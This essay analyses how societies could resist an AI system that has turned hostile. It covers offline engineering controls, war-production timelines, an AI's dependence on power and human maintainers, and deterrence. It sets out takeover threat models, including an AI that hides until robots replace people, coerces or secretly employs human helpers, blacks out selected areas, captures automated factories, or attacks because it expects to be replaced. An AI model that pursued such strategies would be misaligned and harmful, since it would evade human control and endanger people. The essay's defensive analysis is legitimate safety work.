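The method has four steps. An imaginary steelworks that makes armour plate can illustrate them:

1. **Rank the consequences.** Managers and engineers list the events that would do the most harm and take longest to repair. The steelworks chooses a loss of cooling water, which could destroy its furnace and stop production for a year. It leaves out stolen emails and a day's lost output.
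2. **Map what the function depends on.** The team traces everything involved in cooling the furnace, including pumps, controllers, power, contractors and the documents that describe them.
3. **Plan the attack.** The team works out what an attacker would have to know, reach and change to stop the cooling, and where a defender could interrupt it.
4. **Change the plant.** The steelworks installs a raised tank of water with a valve that a spring opens when the pressure drops. No software controls the valve.

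Attackers could still stop the pumps and reduce the steelworks' production, but the furnace would survive. Recovery would take perhaps a few days instead of a year. Idaho National Laboratory's *TIER 1 ENGAGEMENT EXPECTATIONS* (2021) stresses that the method delivers engineering solutions as well as cyber controls. The laboratory applies it with companies whose work is highly critical to national security.

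The third step produces a written plan for attacking the plant, so the company should keep that plan on paper. The method is best suited to protecting equipment that takes many months to replace. It does little about frequent, repairable disruption. An adversary that can't wreck any furnace might still stop hundreds of factories for a day at a time, and the lost days would add up.

In July 2026, Steffenson argued in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* that AI had strengthened the case for this approach. For three decades, defenders answered each new kind of attack with a new defence and usually caught up. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then found thousands of serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Work that once took a state months now takes far less time, and many more attackers can do it. Steffenson concluded that the most critical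 functions should not depend entirely on defenders keeping up, and wanted engineers to put those functions' most catastrophic failures "out of digital reach", though other systems could stay connected.

Steffenson manages research at the laboratory that invented the method, and so is likely to favour it. But the reasoning is sound for the worst failures. A better hacker can find more flaws in a controller but has no more success against a spring-loaded valve. The claim that redesign is becoming cheaper relative to continuous defence is weaker, because the essay gives no cost figures for either.

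### Bringing back analogue controls

Analogue controls, like fuses and relief valves, work without a program, so nobody can reprogram them from another country, but somebody has to visit the site to adjust them.

After the 2015 attack, several US senators proposed a programme to study such controls for the electricity grid. Senator Angus King's office said the attack could have been worse if Ukraine had not relied on manual technology, according to Utility Dive. The bill proposed using "retro" technology to isolate the grid's most important controls, and options for the pilot projects included analogue devices, purpose-built controls and manual procedures. In July 2019, the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources recommended the bill, which would create a two-year programme for the national laboratories to work with energy companies.

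Congress included the idea in the defence act for 2020. As a result, the Department of Energy set up a group of energy companies, equipment makers, researchers and officials, which it describes in *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force*. Over two years, the group studied technology and standards for industrial controls and identified new categories of weakness in those controls.

The original bill was about isolating the grid's vital controls with older technology. The task force's work fed into a national strategy which, as CESER describes it, uses design decisions and engineering controls to block cyberattacks or limit the harm they do. Cyber-informed engineering is still in the department's plan for 2026 to 2030, where CESER describes it as a way to design physical systems that have digital connections, sensors and controls. This later approach mostly accepts digital controls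 and limits the damage they can cause, which is more practical for a large modern grid but leaves more for an intruder to disrupt.

### The case against isolation

Companies connected their factories to outside networks because one control room can then run many sites, suppliers can fix faults remotely, and a factory that knows exactly when parts will arrive can store fewer of them. Steffenson concedes that digital integration is cheap and profitable, and that companies put off paying for resilience because its value is almost impossible to measure until they need it.

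Manual operation takes many more people. Covering one post around the clock takes about five workers, so a company that had to put one person in each of 50 unmanned substations would need about 250. In a war, the army would also be calling up workers, so a country that relied on manual operation might run short of them much sooner than Soviet industry did.

Cutting off digital monitoring also makes equipment less safe and less reliable. Sensors can detect an overheating bearing long before it fails. SANS notes that power companies have often temporarily lost their central control systems without a blackout, but says that running without them adds risk. Losing monitoring also weakens security. SANS and E-ISAC advise companies to search their networks continuously for unusual activity, which is difficult if the machines keep no digital records. A one-way data diode solves part of this problem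 by letting readings out, but outside experts who see a fault still can't correct it remotely.

A single company may be better off staying connected. Suppose that being able to work offline reduces a factory's output by 1 percent each year and would prevent a ten-week stoppage, which would lose 19 percent of a year's output. The preparation is then worthwhile only if the chance of such a stoppage is above about 5 percent a year. Many owners would estimate a lower chance, and they may be right in peacetime.

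A shutdown can cost a country far more than it costs the company. CyberMaterial reports an estimate that the shutdown cost JLR £108 million a week for five weeks, or £540 million, while the estimated loss to the British economy was £1.9 billion. A company deciding how much to spend on resilience has little reason to count its suppliers' losses, let alone the danger of losing a war. Governments therefore have a strong reason to pay for offline capability in a few industries, such as power, water, medicines and ammunition. This reasoning doesn't justify isolating every factory, which would make the country poorer and less able to pay for its defence, as opponents of isolation rightly argue.

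### How long weapons production takes to expand

Even a well-prepared factory that kept working through three months of isolation would have little time to expand production. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in April 1941. The plant completed its first bomber about 17 months later and took about three years to reach more than 400 a month. Ford had the support of an industrial economy that no enemy could attack.

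Recent expansion has been no faster. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States was making about 14,000 standard 155 mm artillery shells a month. The US Army aimed to reach 100,000 a month by October 2025. In mid-2025, about 40 months after the invasion, it was making about 40,000 and had postponed the target to 2026. At that average pace, three months would add about 2,000 shells a month, or 14 percent of the original output. The first three months of a real expansion would probably add less, because builders and toolmakers must finish their work before the new lines produce anything.

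Peacetime budgets slowed the Army down, and a country under attack would try harder. A factory that runs one shift could in principle triple its output by running three, without new machines, but it would need trained workers for the extra shifts and would use 90 days of parts in 30. Production of simple weapons also expands faster than production of shells or bombers. Ukraine went from making thousands of small drones in 2022 to well over a million in 2024, but it relied heavily on parts from China, which an isolated country might be unable to import.

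During three months of isolation, a country would fight mostly with the weapons and production lines it already had. To expand production sooner, it would have to pay in peacetime for spare lines with their own tools, parts and trained crews, and leave them idle until it needed them.

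## What the adversary depends on and whom a delay helps

An embedded adversary also has to keep itself running through those three months. It depends on processors and electricity that the defender's technicians maintain. Clausewitz's invader weakened as it moved away from its depots, whereas an embedded adversary has its supplies around it. It can still lose them if the defender cuts them off or its own attack destroys them.

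### Five things an AI system needs

Gruetzemacher calls such needs survival dependencies and lists five kinds: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production and power. He thinks an advanced AI system would need all five to operate worldwide, though some of them might be enough to keep it running in one region. People still do essential work in all five.

| Dependency | What the AI system gets from it | Work that people still do |
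|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Processors and cooling | Replacing failed parts, repairing pumps and fans |
| Networks | Contact between copies, and control of distant machines | Climbing poles and crawling through ducts to mend cables |
| Robots | The ability to move and handle things | Building and repairing the robots, and jobs that need good hands |
| Production | Chips, spare parts and new machines | Mining, running chip plants, adjusting machinery |
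| Power | Electricity for the other four | Running power stations, mending lines, delivering fuel |

These needs become urgent at different times. A data centre that loses grid power commonly has enough diesel for a day or two, and then somebody has to bring more. Broken fans and cut cables would disable parts of the system over weeks or months. Processors last for years, so an AI system could keep running for a long time without new ones, though it could not expand much. The adversary therefore needs power engineers almost at once and chip makers only much later.

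Robots might eventually do all this work. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI testing organisation METR, proposed self-sufficiency as a milestone for AI in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. An AI population would reach it if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. It would have to maintain the power grid and, in time, mine quartz, etch chips and build new data centres. Cotra wrote that AI systems clearly could not do this yet, but thought it more likely than not that they could within ten years.

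Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate that forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Lee, a journalist who has long covered robots, gives a median of 50 years and less than a 10 percent chance within 20. He once saw delivery robots working well on a university campus and expected them to be everywhere soon, but six years later they are still uncommon. Robots have clumsy hands and break down, and much of what chip workers know isn't in any manual. Lee thinks that if all those workers vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on exactly these jobs because automating them is profitable, and that a capable system could learn the rest from textbooks and by trial and error.

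Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people an AI-run economy would need during the transition. Cotra suggests that millions of robots and a few thousand people might be enough. Lee thinks the number of people would be far higher, possibly tens of millions, because the jobs robots can't finish are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 percent of the work, that person has to be at the mine.

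Lee's delivery robots are weak evidence about an adversary, because an adversary's robots would not need to make a profit. His point about scattered jobs is stronger. An AI system that could do 99 percent of every task would still stop working if nobody did the remaining 1 percent.

### What killing everyone would require

The most demanding version of this problem is an AI system that tries to kill everybody. In 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND studied whether one could succeed, and Vermeer summarises the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change as possible means of extinction.

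Launching all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of diseases could come close to killing everyone, but the AI system would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. A few hundred million tons of the most powerful industrial greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable if inspectors did not detect their production.

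The team concluded that an AI system would need four things, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

1. It has human extinction as an objective.
2. It controls the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
3. It can persuade people to help it and to hide its actions for long enough.
4. It can carry on without people, because finishing the job would take further work after society had begun to collapse.

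The first condition may be too strict. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if an AI system did not care about people and used the world's resources for its own ends, people would tend to die as a side effect, even if the system had no wish to kill them.

Defeating one country requires much less than causing human extinction, because the adversary only has to end the country's ability to resist, not hunt down survivors in remote areas. It still has to control physical systems, and for now it needs people's help. But it has to manage without human maintainers only if its own attack kills them, drives them away or stops them from working.

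### Why an early attack could backfire

AI Impacts, a research group, argued early on that an AI system that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself as well, because people run the power stations and make the many replacement parts it would need. Cotra agrees that AI systems would have to become self-sufficient before they killed everyone.

Causing a national blackout would be a smaller mistake of the same kind, because the adversary would lose whatever share of its computing depended on the grid. An adversary with 80 percent of its copies in the defender's data centres would lose most of its strength within days, just as it needed to exploit the confusion, while one with only 2 percent there would lose very little.

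This makes the argument much stronger for some countries than for others. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that most AI chips are in American data centres. An adversary that blacked out the United States might therefore do itself serious harm, while one that blacked out a country with few data centres would lose less computing and could carry on from abroad.

Even a worldwide blackout might not destroy the adversary. A small model can run on one processor, which a large roof of solar panels and some batteries could power. Scattered copies could survive this way for years, but they would have little contact with one another and no way to replace broken parts. An early attack does harm the attacker, but calling it "suicide" overstates the harm unless the attack also removes everyone who might one day reconnect the power.

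### Ways around the dependence

A careful adversary could choose what to damage. If it controlled the grid's switches, it could black out barracks, ports and ministries while leaving its own data centres running. Grid operators already disconnect selected districts when power is short, so the equipment to do this exists.

But selective damage shows the defender where to look first, for example if the lights stay on around three data centres in a dark province. The adversary could leave other districts lit as decoys, but that would leave the defender with more working infrastructure. On a shared grid, the damage could also spread to the data centres the adversary meant to spare.

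Gruetzemacher suggests a safeguard that would work well against this tactic. Every large power system would have a physical shutdown that people control and no network command can bypass, and restarting the system would require two people to identify themselves in person. The adversary could still switch off the defender's power, but it could not guarantee its own power supply.

Human help is a more serious problem for the defender. Cotra notes that AI systems could manipulate or force people into building what they need, perhaps in secret, and could even hold power over the world while still depending on people for physical work. Cotra and Lee discuss one version of this, in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI system tells them exactly what to do. Lee thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could replace those people, though he hopes nobody would put up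 with it. According to Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has described superintelligent systems coaching unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an adversary that has already won could order one part of the population to kill another, as human rulers have done, and would have no reason to hurry. This is a good reply to the claim that people could always outlast an AI system. It is less relevant to the fight for power, because it assumes the AI system has already won.

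Employing helpers in secret is risky for the adversary because any of them could report it. If 1,000 people knew whom they were working for, and each had a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in any month, the chance of no report in the first month would be under 1 percent. Open threats remove the need for secrecy but invite resistance. That resistance may be limited, as it was in occupied France, where factories and railways worked for Germany for four years.

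The adversary may not need to recruit anyone to keep it running. Engineers operate a power station because hospitals, homes and their own families need electricity, but the station also powers the data centre the adversary runs on. As long as the country keeps working, people maintain the adversary without knowing it. They would stop only if the government were willing to shut down the infrastructure the adversary depends on and the public could live without it.

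The adversary could also wait until robots had made people unnecessary. It might not have to do anything in the meantime, because companies are already trying to automate chip plants, warehouses and power stations. Cotra expects a period in which nobody can tell whether the few people still involved are essential. During that period, a defender could lose its main hold over the adversary, which is the adversary's need for people, without realising it.

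Waiting is also risky for the adversary, because somebody may find it first. Suppose defenders have a 20 percent chance each year of discovering it and removing every copy. Its chance of surviving is then 33 percent over five years, 11 percent over ten, and about one in 70,000 over 50. If Cotra is right about robots, hiding until people are unnecessary might well work, but if Lee is right, it is almost certain to fail unless the adversary can hide far better than this.

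Gruetzemacher points out that an AI system may take large risks, even when its chances are poor, if it knows its developer will soon replace it with a newer one. A patient adversary is therefore more plausible if it has copies that no developer can retire.

### A race between two kinds of industry

Suppose the adversary gets past this stage and has some industry of its own, which runs without human workers. Both sides are now building weapons. The defender's output triples in a year, while the adversary's doubles every six months and so quadruples. The adversary starts with a tenth of the defender's output:

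| Years of delay | Defender's output | Adversary's output | Adversary's output as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 1 | 300 | 40 | 13% |
| 2 | 900 | 160 | 18% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 640 | 24% |

Each year of delay multiplies the adversary's relative strength by 4/3. If A and D are the starting outputs of the adversary and the defender, then after t years:

adversary's share = (A ÷ D) × (4/3)ᵗ

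At this rate, the adversary matches the defender's output after eight years. If it had started with half of the defender's output, it would take less than two and a half years.

The result reverses if the adversary's output doubles every eight months instead of every six. It then grows 2.8-fold a year, more slowly than the defender's, and the adversary's share shrinks for as long as the race lasts. The turning point is a doubling time of about seven and a half months. The difference between six and eight months is well within the error of any forecast, so a government could easily be wrong about which side a delay helps.

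Even in the version where the adversary grows faster, a short delay does the defender little harm. The defender's lead grows from 90 units at the start to more than 2,000 after three years, although its relative advantage narrows. The outcome depends on whether the defender uses that lead while it lasts.

The defender's growth also has a limit that the table leaves out. A country at war raises weapons output quickly by moving workers and machines from other production. If weapons start at 5 percent of the country's total output, tripling them every year would use up the whole economy in less than three years. After that, weapons output can grow only as fast as the economy does. Industry that builds its own workers could sustain the fast growth for longer.

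### How fast could AI-run industry grow?

No independent AI-run industry exists today, so the adversary has no output of its own to double. Estimates of how fast such an industry would grow come from economic models and from robots that people make.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses the US government's tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He applies John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. Today's economy can't come near that rate because new factories would have nobody to staff them, and people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Binder finds that if robots could do all the work, physical output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it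 would double every 20 months.

Growth would be slower at first. Binder expects total production to take several years to double after AI systems first become able to do all human mental work, and electricity generation to take about four years. Robots and the machines that make them are scarce today.

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, look at the factories and parts this would take. They estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, doubling every six months, but they warn against trusting a trend that began with a few hundred. Most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. They also collected figures for wartime production, which give a sense of how fast a determined defender can grow:

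| Product or economy | Growth in a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| American tanks, Second World War | 4.5-fold | 6 months |
| Humanoid robots, 2022–2025 | 4-fold | 6 months |
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| Four-legged robots, 2022–2025 | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
| Fully automated economy, in Binder's model | 2-fold | 12 months |
| The same economy reinvesting half its output | 1.5-fold | 20 months |
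| Robotic arms, 2022–2025 | 1.1-fold | 8 years |

By these figures, the race example assumes unusually fast growth for both sides. The defender's whole weapons output would have to triple every year, which is slightly faster than American fighter production grew in the Second World War, but slower than tank production did. After 2022, American shell production took more than three years to nearly triple. An adversary that doubled every six months would grow twice as fast each year as Binder's whole economy. If both sides grew at more ordinary speeds, say 1.5-fold a year for the defender and 2-fold for the adversary, delay would still favour the adversary, which would still draw level after eight years.

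Some forecasts are much faster. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss an "industrial explosion" in three phases: AI systems direct human workers, then robots build more robots, and finally machines assemble products atom by atom. They also discuss the case for industry that doubles every week. Natural resources would end such growth long before a full year, which would multiply output more than four quadrillion times. But even two months of it would multiply output about 400-fold, which no reserve or wartime mobilisation could match.

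Weekly doubling depends on technology that nobody has built, but the robot phase depends on factories, workers and parts that we can count. Denain and Rivière calculate that making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, 40,000 people to build them and at least as many to run them. Building a new factory takes six to nine months at best in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Today's supply of precision gears would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if the gears were used for nothing else.

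An adversary could hardly hide an industry of that size. The factories would stand in known places, draw a great deal of power, and receive truckloads of parts. An AI system that had needed no territory while it ran on other people's computers would now have territory that the defender could bomb. Binder's model leaves out this possibility because it describes an economy at peace. To win the race in the example, the adversary would have to grow for years within range of the defender's weapons, or persuade the defender that the factories were the defender's own.

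That last danger is the most likely. A country that automates quickly to stay ahead of its rivals would build the robots, mines and factories itself, and an adversary inside its networks could take them over once they were ready. Binder calculates that if an economy doubles every year, a two-year head start gives four times the production, and thinks governments would find that very hard to turn down. The defender would then start the race with little, because the adversary would have captured the defender's output.

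### Can resilience prevent the attack?

If growth eventually favours the adversary, it helps to discourage an attack from the start. RAND's Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose something like this for rival states in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They worry that governments will take dangerous risks to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most work, if they expect the winner to gain a lasting advantage. Their strategy borrows from the Cold War, when each superpower kept enough weapons safe from a surprise attack that striking first made little sense. The strategy, which is not meant to win the AGI race or slow it down, would have the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter its rivals' AI-enabled weapons.

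Rideout is a plan for dealing with other governments, which have cities to lose and can partly read one another's intentions. Gruetzemacher applies a similar idea to hostile AI systems, which would have more reason to believe a threat to shut down infrastructure if the country could feed itself during the shutdown. He suggests starting with food because researchers already know a good deal about feeding people after a catastrophe.

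Whether this works depends on what the AI system stands to lose. Suppose that it attacks only if:

p × V > Q

The adversary attacks if pV is greater than Q, where p is its chance of success, V is how much it values success, and Q is how much it values carrying on quietly. This assumes that failure is worth nothing to it. Suppose V is 100 and Q is 30. If its chance of success is 40 percent, pV is 40 and it attacks. If the defender's preparations cut that chance to 20 percent, pV falls to 20 and it stays quiet. But a system that expects its developer to delete it next month may put Q at only 5, and then it attacks even at 20 percent. Deterrence therefore works best on an adversary with a future to protect, which the desperate system that Gruetzemacher describes does not have.

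All this assumes that the AI system weighs its options roughly as a strategist would. Gruetzemacher accepts that deterrence does nothing about accidents, in which no AI system is planning anything.

The two plans also conflict in one respect. Frelinger and Mueller want AI infrastructure that is hard to knock out, which makes sense if the enemy is another state. But if the adversary runs on that infrastructure, stronger data centres with their own power supplies would protect the adversary too. Gruetzemacher wants society to be able to do without data centres for a while. A country could do both by hardening its data centres against outsiders and keeping an off switch that only its own people can reach, but it would have to plan for this when it built them.

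RAND's Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives governments a reason to spend money on resilience even if no hostile AI system ever appears. AI systems will cause accidents, and the damage reduces what a country gains from AI. A country that adopts AI later but handles accidents better could therefore overtake the leader. In an economy like Binder's, if accidents held the leader to 1.5-fold growth a year while a more careful rival doubled, a fourfold lead would disappear in about five years. Jackson is mostly writing about incidents far smaller than a national catastrophe, so the argument supports preparing in general but provides little evidence about whether the preparations would survive a deliberate attack.

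### When waiting costs the defender its options

A defender can use a quiet year to fill warehouses and train crews, but during that year it may also lose the power to control AI at all. *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (which Yudkowsky co-founded), examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI if they later decided they had to.

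Barnett starts from a possible international agreement under which governments would cap the computing used to train any AI model, gather AI chips in data centres that inspectors could monitor, and check that their rivals did the same. He lists 15 ways in which this could become impractical, in four groups. Chips could spread to places nobody tracks, better methods could make the computing limit useless, or somebody could train or release a dangerous model. The agreement could also become politically unworkable, because people had come to depend on AI or because governments refused inspections.

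He considers five of the 15 almost impossible to reverse, including better training methods and the release of a dangerous model. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors, but running it takes only a few. The best downloadable models take up about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model is gone.

Falling computing needs are the clearest example of how a delay can do harm. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training took as long as before, a model that needs 10,000 processors today would need about 120 after four years at the slow end of that range, or three after two years at the fast end. Inspectors who can find a building with 10,000 processors would be unable to find three in somebody's garage.

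Barnett thinks nobody will be able to tell in advance when it will become too late to act, so he recommends acting early. Tracking chips and keeping the number of manufacturers small would cost fairly little now. The estimates he relies on differ too widely to show when the deadline falls, but even the lowest supports acting early.

Barnett wants AI chips to stay in a few large data centres, where a government can find them and switch them off. This also conflicts with the usual advice on dispersal. Herzinger wanted governments to spread their computing over many places so that missiles could not destroy it. Governments can safely do this with ordinary records, which need little computing. But containment is a good reason to keep the processors that could run an advanced AI system in a few places, despite the risk from missiles.

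Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any of these preparations would be enough. In their view, if people rush to build AI that is smarter than humans, it will most likely use up the Earth's resources for some purpose of its own and wipe out humanity in the process (*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). Gruetzemacher blames this kind of pessimism for the lack of research on managing a loss of control. He replies that even a superintelligence is bound by physical limits, which defenders can use.

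The two sides partly agree. According to The Spectator, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a new superintelligence would probably need people at first, and might have to manipulate them. Shutdowns, manual controls and offline reserves are meant to exploit that need. The two sides disagree about whether people would notice in time. A superintelligence that understood its dependence on people would behave well until it no longer needed them, and it might reach that point in a way nobody was monitoring. Cotra, for instance, thinks it could direct people and robots to develop tiny self-copying machines in a laboratory, and never need a robot industry.

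Nobody can rule out a superintelligence that could do without people, and a defence that relies on the adversary's need for them would fail against it. This possibility is a reason to doubt that preparation could make superintelligence safe to build, but a much weaker reason to neglect preparation against less capable systems, which would need power engineers and cable crews for years and could make mistakes while they waited. Vermeer thinks AI could conceivably cause extinction but still opposes halting its development, because people care a great deal about its benefits. Barnett wants governments to keep the option of halting it, because a country that waits for a superintelligence to reveal itself may no longer be able to gain time.
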